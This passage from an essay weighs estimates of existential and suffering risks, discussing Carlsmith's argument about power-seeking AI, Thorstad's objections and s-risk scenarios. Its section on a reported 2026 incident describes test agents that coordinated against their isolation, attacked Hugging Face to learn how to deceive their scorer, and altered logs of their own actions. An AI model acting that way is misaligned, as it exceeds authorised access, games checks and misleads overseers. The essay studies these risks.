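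The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls 5 per cent "much too low". Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that the report should be framed around how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. Under that framing, multiplying probabilities can make survival look improbable instead of disaster. If safety depended on six things going right, each with an 80 per cent chance given the others, humanity would have a 26 per cent chance of being safe.

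None of this shows that the probability is high. As Carlsmith says, some events do require many things to happen, and an argument with fewer premises may only leave them unstated. The fallacy is a reason to recheck each number while assuming that the earlier premises are true. Someone who does this and still arrives at 0.1 per cent has not committed the fallacy.

### Premises chosen to reach the conclusion

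Carlsmith also worries about the opposite mistake, which is to start with a catastrophe and look for steps that lead to it. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such visions of the future to be wrong in general. He also admits that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it, and that he is a product of the same selection.

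A list of separate routes to disaster can mislead in the same way as a list of stages, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a true chance of 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one happening is then about 2 per cent. Someone who gives each route 2 per cent, because that feels modest, will get a total of 33 per cent.

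Kahneman's work on the conjunction fallacy helps the sceptic, but he also described an error in the other direction. In a 1974 passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, because they start from the probability of a single one and don't adjust it enough. The conjunction fallacy is less of a problem for Carlsmith's total, because he multiplied the numbers instead of guessing the answer, though it could still affect a premise that contains several claims.

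It is better to ask whether any of his premises contains a hidden claim than whether he wanted to reach the conclusion. Thorstad thinks one of the most important claims is missing from the list.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea covers three claims of very different strength.

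- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal realisation is easy to believe, but the argument about AI depends on catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the human race.

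People often argue for the strongest claim by saying that developers will build systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that they sometimes do. One agent meant to keep tomatoes watered learned to put a bucket over its head, because its reward depended on how many dry tomatoes it could see. Another learned to collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also have a wrong goal, and nobody should fear it. The argument works only if developers build systems that care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or so much about something else that it outweighs everything humans would lose.

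Thorstad doubts that the known examples lead there, since most involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that a system that understands ordinary language and morality is much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally.

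### Theorems about power

Others have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there on average, whatever its goals turned out to be:

Power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. In that total, a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

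Consider an agent that can either shut down for good or enter a room that leads to nine other states, and it can stay in any of them forever. Suppose each of the ten final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. By the formula, the power of being shut down is 0.5, the average of one such reward, and the power of being in the room is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine. Shutdown is the best choice only when it has the highest reward of the ten, which happens one time in ten. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour keeping more options open.

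Thorstad objects that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek power in the theorem's sense in order to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

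Next, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and the room still leads to nine, then 91 per cent of the shufflings favour Dreamland. So either most agents can easily be made harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case we can infer little about its choice from the number of states.

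His last objection is that shuffling a system's rewards is poor evidence about the goals it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. An agent's likely values depend on how it acquires them, and the theorem doesn't take training into account.

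These objections succeed against the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. They do less damage to Carlsmith's premises, which do not mention it.

### What a defender of the argument can say

Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires only that "some" deployed systems seek power, whereas catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. If developers train 50 very different systems, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of having dangerously bad goals, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one has them. A sceptic can fairly answer that developers copy one another's methods, so the chances are not independent, and that one bad system would face opposition from people and the other 49 systems.

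Under the disempowerment premise, power-seeking also grows "in aggregate", so no single system has to seek control of the world. Thousands of them might each take some money, computing power or influence for limited purposes, until together they held so much that people could not get it back. Carlsmith expects that much of this could happen peacefully, through systems selling useful goods and services. That outcome doesn't seem to require catastrophic goal pursuit as Thorstad defines it. But a defender of this version has to explain why people would let it continue and why the loss would be permanent, and Carlsmith's case for individual power-seeking doesn't explain either.

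More importantly, Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. If he is right, nobody should be confident that AI systems will try to take over, but this falls far short of showing that they almost certainly won't. To justify his earlier figure of 0.1 per cent for the difficulty premise, he needs a positive reason to expect safe systems to be easy to build. His best reason is that language models understand morality, but recent tests of AI agents make it look weaker.

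### What AI agents have done so far

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence could support or undermine. It asks whether AI systems know what they are and if they are being trained, whether they develop goals that conflict with human ones, and whether they seek power to achieve their goals.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that "none of the prerequisite phenomena" for an intelligence explosion have appeared in the sixty years since people first discussed one. It names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and strategic misalignment. It concludes that their continued absence should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

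Most of those sixty years provide very little evidence. Carlsmith's argument predicts trouble from systems that can plan and understand their situation, so both sides would expect no trouble before such systems existed. Carlsmith also puts less weight on recursive self-improvement than many other writers do, and none of his six premises mentions it. The absence of strategic misalignment would be better evidence, but that part of the claim is now out of date.

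In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

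Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some also altered parts of the record of their own actions, though METR found only small trials of this.

The agents' reasoning bears directly on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but took part because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused, as a passage quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A model's ability to give the right moral answer is therefore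 weak evidence that it will act on that answer during a long task.

The incident bears on some of Carlsmith's premises much more than on others.

| Premise | What the incident adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Agents planned, divided up work and coordinated for days | Whether they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power |
| Incentives | A leading company ran tens of thousands of such agents | Whether developers could get the same benefits from less independent systems |
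| Difficulty | Capable agents knowingly went beyond their tasks | Whether better training would prevent it |
| Power-seeking | Agents sought access that nobody had authorised | Whether deployed systems would do $1 trillion of damage |
| Disempowerment | Copies of AI systems can cooperate against human wishes | Whether people could lose control permanently |

It has no bearing on the catastrophe premise, which concerns the value of a future without human control.

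In Thorstad's terms, the incident is a clear case of goal pursuit, because the agents sought access and information that would help them get a good score. It is not catastrophic goal pursuit, because they appear to have pursued nothing beyond that score. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of METR's work on agents from February and March 2026, similarly reports 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. But it adds that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking by systems in ordinary use.

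METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI tools to analyse it, and these were often unreliable. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. Thorstad's objection to the theorem makes the question about training especially important. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

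People will disagree about how far the incident should raise the total. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. But Carlsmith was hopeful partly because he expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, and his 35 per cent chance that the power-seeking premise is false depends partly on people responding well. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, though OpenAI says the agents continued to intrude into OpenAI's own systems after that. The attack makes the difficulty premise more believable, but its effect on the disempowerment premise depends largely on how developers and governments respond.

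## Whether astronomical suffering can be dismissed

The best argument that extinction is unlikely is that eight billion people spread over every continent are hard to kill. This argument doesn't rule out s-risks, because astronomical suffering requires a large and widespread population. But it also seems to require things that don't exist yet, such as settlements around other stars or machines that can feel pain, so many people who take extinction seriously regard s-risks as science fiction.

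### Three ways it could come about

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by their cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something that somebody wants. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate enormous numbers of human minds to learn how people behave, without regard for whether those minds suffered.

In an agential s-risk, someone causes the harm on purpose. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten to bring about the worst outcome it could to make the other side give in, and might then carry out the threat.

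A natural s-risk arises without a powerful agent. Hunger, disease and predation might torment animals on many planets, as they do on Earth. Baumann would call the risk incidental if human settlers had brought the animals there. He worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* argues, however, that other planets could have animals even though we see no civilisations on them. It adds that our descendants might not help such animals, since people do little for wild animals now.

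Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that together they may cover only a small fraction of the risk. A medieval scholar could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and we may be as badly placed to foresee how astronomical suffering could arise. This is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility altogether just because one scenario sounds silly. But nobody can say how much probability the unimagined scenarios add, so they don't support any particular estimate.

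### Which outcomes count

People who disagree about the likelihood of s-risks are often talking about different outcomes, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes three of them.

| Outcome | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers so badly that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history |
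| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Of all the people who will ever live, more have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones |

A future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones would contain astronomical suffering, even though the happy would far outnumber the unhappy. In a population that large, suffering would be astronomical if just one individual in ten billion had a terrible life. Anyone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy should therefore think astronomical suffering fairly likely, unless they also expect our descendants to prevent almost every terrible life.

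80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, makes a similar distinction in its profile *‘S-risks’*. The group considers some future suffering very likely and thinks the amount could vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction have a very low probability, "much lower than risks of human extinction".

Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists mainly to reduce s-risks, concedes in its guide that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. "Much less likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. The superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction a 1 per cent chance by 2100. If the worst s-risks were a hundred times less likely than that, their probability would equal Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. At a thousand times less likely, it would be below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's.

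### The comparison with extinction from AI

In *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), Max Daniel (2017) makes the boldest claim about likelihood. He argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. People who fear extinction from AI already expect superintelligent machines, he says, and most current theories of mind allow that machines could suffer. Someone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks therefore has to explain why.

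Daniel also denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal's hell rests on one set of ancient books, and nobody can show that it is more probable than the hells of rival religions, whereas worries about s-risks draw on science and past human behavior. The distinction is fair because it gives a reason to expect some outcomes more than others, but it doesn't show how probable those outcomes are.

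He also passes quickly over some extra steps in his comparison with extinction. Carlsmith gave about a 5 per cent chance to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that digital minds can suffer and, if they can, a 20 per cent chance that an AI in control would create astronomical numbers of suffering ones. The chance of an s-risk by this route would then be 0.5 per cent, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's figure and 50 times Buffon's threshold. A sceptic might put the two extra steps at 10 per cent and 1 per cent instead, which gives 1 in 20,000. That is a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure, and it falls below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's.

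Whether astronomical suffering can be dismissed therefore depends on the extra steps, especially on why an AI would create minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor give three reasons.

The first involves what they call suffering subroutines. A wide variety of animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that pain is a simple way to guide behaviour. An AI that built vast numbers of workers might make them capable of pain for the same reason. It might have less use for happiness. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific useful responses, while joy leads people to play and so to build up skills, strength and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything their jobs required might not want them to develop such things themselves.

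The second is "mind crime", Bostrom's name for the mistreatment of simulated minds. An AI might simulate the whole evolution of life to estimate how likely it was to meet aliens, and recreate the suffering of Earth's wild animals in the process.

In the third scenario, called flawed realisation, an AI gets human values mostly right but makes a disastrous mistake. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could enforce them everywhere.

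The last kind of failure has a small precedent. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people had rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible. An AI indifferent to human values would be unlikely to seek out suffering, but a similar error might be enough to make an AI that had almost learned to prevent suffering maximise it instead. The bug makes such a reversal believable, but it is very weak evidence that one could happen in a system powerful enough to affect whole galaxies, whose developers would have far more reason to check for errors.

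### Four reasons not to neglect s-risks

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an essay by another group that works on s-risks, accepts that it may be sensible to ignore extremely small probabilities. It then gives four reasons to think that the probability of an s-risk is not that small:

- astronomical suffering could come about in many different ways;
- the causes are familiar, since cruelty, indifference and nature have all produced enormous suffering before;
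- technology keeps giving people new ways to cause suffering, including ways that nobody can yet foresee;
- the future population could be so large that harm to a tiny fraction of it would be astronomical.

The familiar causes are the most useful evidence because they show that large-scale suffering can happen without a strange new motive. Technology produced nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, but also better painkillers and vaccines, so we can't tell from technological progress alone whether suffering will grow or shrink. Population size affects the scale of a disaster more than its probability, although a larger population makes the first of Sotala and Gloor's outcomes much easier to reach.

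The Center for Reducing Suffering admits that nobody can calculate the probability of astronomical suffering, but concludes that it would be unreasonable to treat it as negligible. That conclusion needs a rough lower limit on the probability and a threshold to compare it with. The Center gives neither in its essay, and says that any threshold feels somewhat arbitrary. Its best basis for a lower limit is the argument from many routes, which allows some arithmetic.

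### Adding up the routes

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the same argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay. They wrote that each scenario may be improbable, but that the chance of at least one happening may be fairly high.

The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the routes. The table supposes that there are five.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Each route has an independent 1% chance | 4.9% |
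| Each has a 1% chance, but only if humanity settles space or creates digital minds, which has a 10% chance | 0.49% |
| Each has an independent chance of one in a million | 5 in a million |

The first row is 1 − 0.99⁵, which assumes that the routes are independent. The Center for Reducing Suffering partly supports this assumption by pointing out that a proof that digital minds are impossible would not remove the risks from animal farming or tyranny. But farming or tyranny would probably have to spread far beyond the Earth to reach an astronomical scale. If nobody ever settles space or creates digital minds, almost all the routes are ruled out together.

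The second row allows for this, and the total falls to a tenth of what it was. That reduction applies only if the 1 per cent for each route assumes that space is settled or digital minds are created. If the 1 per cent already includes the 10 per cent chance of that condition being met, then each route must have a 10 per cent chance once it is met. The chance of at least one is then 10 per cent of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 4.1 per cent, so the shared condition makes little difference.

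The third row is the most helpful to a sceptic. The total probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual routes, so five very improbable routes remain very improbable together. Five in a million is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, though it is still ten billion times Monton's. Reaching Buffon's would take about a hundred one-in-a-million routes. The argument from many routes therefore can't replace evidence about each route.

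Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that better methods of giving AI human values might make an indifferent AI less likely but an AI that almost has those values more likely. So a sceptic who expects people to solve the problem of controlling AI can't for that reason alone dismiss every way AI could lead to astronomical suffering.

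### Almost nobody wants suffering

The most natural objection is that nearly everybody wants to be happy and very few people want others to suffer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale could probably also give its members lives worth living. He later accepted that competition might gradually eliminate everything worth caring about, even in a technologically advanced civilisation. The objection is still strong against futures that somebody has deliberately filled with suffering. Daniel largely accepts it, and says evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of his worry.

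Factory farming shows that good intentions give little protection against suffering that arises as a side effect. Hardly anyone who buys a chicken wants it to have suffered, and most would prefer, other things equal, that it hadn't. Yet the number of land animals that people kill for meat each year rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the cheapest ways of raising them make their lives miserable. Factory farming is not itself an s-risk under Baumann's definition, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

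Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, reads the same history more hopefully. He thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They farm animals in cruel conditions because that is the cheapest way to get meat. If meat grown from cells became cheaper, the cruelty could end without anyone becoming kinder, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. West admits that laziness could also produce suffering, for example in games whose simulated characters could feel what players did to them.

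West's hope depends on whether suffering will be the most efficient way to get things done, and nobody knows this about minds that don't exist yet. Bostrom imagines digital workers who are more productive when anxious or miserable than when happy. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but only because he thinks their happiness would suit their employers. Evolution's reliance on pain is some evidence for the gloomier view. But evolution could only modify existing animals, whereas an engineer might design a worker that responds to damage without suffering from it. If that is easy, one of the main incidental routes to astronomical suffering mostly disappears, but otherwise someone has to be willing to fund the work.

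### Whether progress will remove it

A related objection is that richer and more capable societies will get rid of suffering anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists some good evidence for this in its guide. People live longer, healthier and more satisfied lives than they used to, and have extended their moral concern to more kinds of beings. The Center even says that severe suffering may well disappear by default if no s-risk occurs.

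The trend is less reassuring when animals are included. Althaus and Gloor argue in the Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier essay that technology has so far worsened the suffering humans inflict on animals. The trend could also stop. An AI that took control would have a strong incentive to keep its goals unchanged, since it would judge any change by the goals it already had. If those goals allowed suffering, moral progress among humans might come too late to prevent it.

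Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, gives a more unusual reason for optimism. A civilisation might use part of its resources to produce as much happiness as possible from each unit of energy, and somebody else might do the same with suffering. If the two were equally easy to produce, even a slight preference for happiness could result in more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, but it does not prevent astronomical suffering, because happiness in one place doesn't remove suffering in another. They add that the ability to produce suffering so efficiently would make threats to do so more dangerous.

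Optimism about the overall balance of happiness and suffering has the same problem. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected future happiness to exceed future suffering by a million to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this far too high, and says that such an extreme ratio would need enormous amounts of evidence. But even this ratio implies astronomical suffering if the population is large enough. If one miserable life contains as much suffering as a happy life contains happiness, a future with 10³⁵ happy people would also contain 10²⁹ miserable ones, a billion billion times as many people as have ever lived.

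### If machines cannot suffer

Many of the scenarios require digital minds that can suffer, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible. Daniel is probably right that most current theories allow for them in principle, but they could still be rare. Sotala and Gloor explain that if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create large numbers of suffering ones without trying. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, it would be less common.

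AI has advanced enormously since 2017, which makes the powerful systems in these scenarios more plausible. Whether any machine can suffer remains disputed, and that uncertainty is part of the danger. Daniel suggests that the first artificial minds capable of suffering might be unable to communicate in language, and that people could create them in huge numbers without noticing anything wrong.

A sceptic who is confident that machines cannot suffer can greatly reduce the possible scale of suffering. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ digital minds, a quadrillion times the ten billion people who might live on an Earth-like planet. But excluding machines doesn't rule out s-risks. If ten billion people lived on each of a billion planets, and one in a million of them had a life of severe suffering, there would be 10¹³ such lives, about a hundred for every human who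 has ever lived. If animal suffering counts, settlers who brought wildlife with them would add far more.

### Guesses instead of forecasts

A sceptic may fairly complain that hardly anyone who takes s-risks seriously has estimated how likely they are. Daniel compares them with extinction from AI but gives no probability. Sotala and Gloor say they are of "comparable severity and probability" to risks of extinction, but support this by describing how s-risks could happen, not by estimating their likelihood. 80,000 Hours calls its low figure a guess and says the probability is hard to know because the subject is so neglected. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

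The 2022 forecasting tournament is a poor guide to s-risks. Its main questions were about catastrophe and extinction by 2100, and an s-risk that depended on settling other stars might not arrive for thousands of years. Forecasters would also have to agree on which of Sotala and Gloor's outcomes they were predicting. Their estimates would be more useful for some of the earlier steps, such as whether people will create digital minds in large numbers this century, but would not show whether those minds suffer.

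Selection probably affects both sides of the argument. Daniel, Sotala and Gloor all worked for an organisation devoted to reducing s-risks when they made their claims. On the other side, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and tend to believe what they would like to be true. That may explain why so few people study s-risks, but it doesn't show that those few are right about how probable s-risks are.

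### What Tail Discounting leaves out

A sceptic who cannot show that s-risks are improbable enough to ignore altogether might still be able to ignore the worst of them. Tail Discounting ignores the worst and best possible outcomes. It still counts extinction if the chance of something worse is large enough, but it discards the worst s-risks first because no outcomes are worse.

The following example uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and arbitrary units of suffering. All other bad futures are milder than these two.

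| Outcome | Probability | Units of suffering | Expected units | Expected units after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst s-risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 10 million | 0 |
| Lesser s-risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | About 910 |

The cut removes all of the worst s-risk, and the rest of its allowance removes 9 per cent of the lesser one. This removes more than 99.99 per cent of the two s-risks' combined expected suffering.

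Most expected suffering may come from a few very unlikely disasters. The Center for Reducing Suffering discussed that possibility in 2020, in connection with the suggestion that suffering follows the same pattern as wars and natural disasters, where a few rare events cause much of the harm. If so, Tail Discounting ignores the cases that someone trying to reduce suffering would most want to prevent, and they may well see this as a flaw in the rule rather than a reason to stop worrying. Beckstead and Thomas's point about limits on the badness of suffering supports this objection, since it is hard to believe that additional misery matters less because there is already so much.

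The rule also lets a sceptic dismiss less than he may want. With Buffon's threshold, it removes a total probability of at most 1 in 10,000 from the bottom of the list, however many separate s-risks he finds there. If all the s-risks together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, at least nine tenths of that probability remains. With Monton's threshold, the rule would remove almost nothing in this example.

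### Measuring suffering against what we expect

All these comparisons measure s-risks against suffering so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead counts an event as an s-risk only if it would cause a significant amount of suffering relative to expected future suffering. That expectation includes only suffering that our actions could affect.

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the future will contain one unit of severe suffering and a 1 per cent chance that it will contain 10,000 units. The expected amount is 0.99 + 100, or about 101 units. The unlikely future contributes 99 per cent of this, so it is an s-risk. The likely future probably isn't one, even if its single unit is a billion times all the suffering in Earth's history, because that unit is less than a hundredth of the expected amount.

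This definition answers the objection that any large future would count as an s-risk because somebody in it is bound to suffer. But it also means that an s-risk need not be likely. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ units of suffering. It adds 1,000 expected units, about ten times as much as everything else combined, so it qualifies as an s-risk. Someone who discounts small probabilities can refuse to act on it for the same reason he refuses to pay Pascal's mugger.

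But he can't dismiss s-risks entirely in this way, because the standard changes with his beliefs. Once he has removed the one-in-a-trillion case, expected suffering falls back to about 101 units, and the 1 per cent case again accounts for most of it. If he found good reasons to rule that out too, only the one ordinary unit would be left. It was too small to count before, but it would now be all the suffering he expected. He would still have to ask what could be done about familiar kinds of suffering, such as farming, war and disease, in a much larger population.

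## How confident a near-zero estimate can be

The lowest published estimates of extinction risk are close to one in a trillion. Each depends on an argument that may contain a mistake, such as a calculation from physics or a curve fitted to past wars. The chance of a mistake is usually much higher than one in a trillion, which limits what a sceptic can conclude from the estimate.

### Allowing for a mistake

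Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has found the probability of X on the assumption that A is true. To decide anything, we need the probability without that assumption:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

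Suppose a calculation gives the catastrophe one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²). The calculation looks very solid, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. Even if it is unsound, the catastrophe has only one chance in a million. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻¹² + (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁰

The second term is a hundred times the first, so the overall probability is about one in ten billion. An expert's claim that the catastrophe is impossible would only set the first term to zero, and the total would still be about one in ten billion.

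Doubt about the argument behind an estimate affects a high estimate much less than a near-zero one. Suppose an argument for a 10 per cent risk has an even chance of being worthless, and the risk is zero if it is. The estimate falls to 5 per cent. Now suppose an argument for a risk of 10⁻¹² has an even chance of being worthless, and the risk is one in a million if it is. The estimate rises about 500,000-fold, to about one in two million.

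Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument may be wrong too. But someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of being right would still have to raise the estimate in the first example from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻¹¹.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain serious mistakes, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest errors. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying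 errors.

Physicists may be more careful than this, and many of these errors would not have changed a paper's conclusion. But journals retract only the papers whose flaws someone has noticed. So 1 in 1,000 seems a fair guess for the chance that a good paper has a serious flaw, and one in a million would be very hard to defend. Bostrom's published calculation about future lives needed only a few multiplications, yet it was off by a factor of ten billion.

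An argument can fail even if its arithmetic is right. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces extra heat. Even when the theory is good enough, the model built from it can leave something out. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to have a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

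### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who built the atomic bomb seem to have been the first people to calculate seriously whether they might destroy the world. In 1942, Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether a nuclear explosion could make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei fused. Fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls working on the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

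*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb went off in July 1945. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin therefore assumed a pessimistic value for the fusion rate. They compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their one worry, that the ratio of loss to gain fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. No bomb then planned could have produced such temperatures.

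Later measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the three had assumed. The three had also left out a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests later doubled the amount of this carbon in the air, but the omission did not affect their conclusion because their pessimistic assumption had left room for error.

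The only probability anyone attached to this danger seems not to have been calculated. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been above a certain level. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives that level as three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million, nine times lower. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

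Bethe said he was completely certain that the air would not catch fire, and he had good reasons. But neither he nor Compton could have justified putting the probability at 10⁻¹². Los Alamos, which produced the reassuring report, also designed the Castle Bravo bomb and overlooked a reaction that provided most of its energy.

### Kent's test

In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. People worried that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the planet.

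The physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek examined this and other fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They concluded that "compelling arguments" from established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe. They also argued from experience that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a similar argument about stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. Any dangerous strangelets made by cosmic rays in space would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would have noticed. From this they calculated that RHIC had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years, and they called the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

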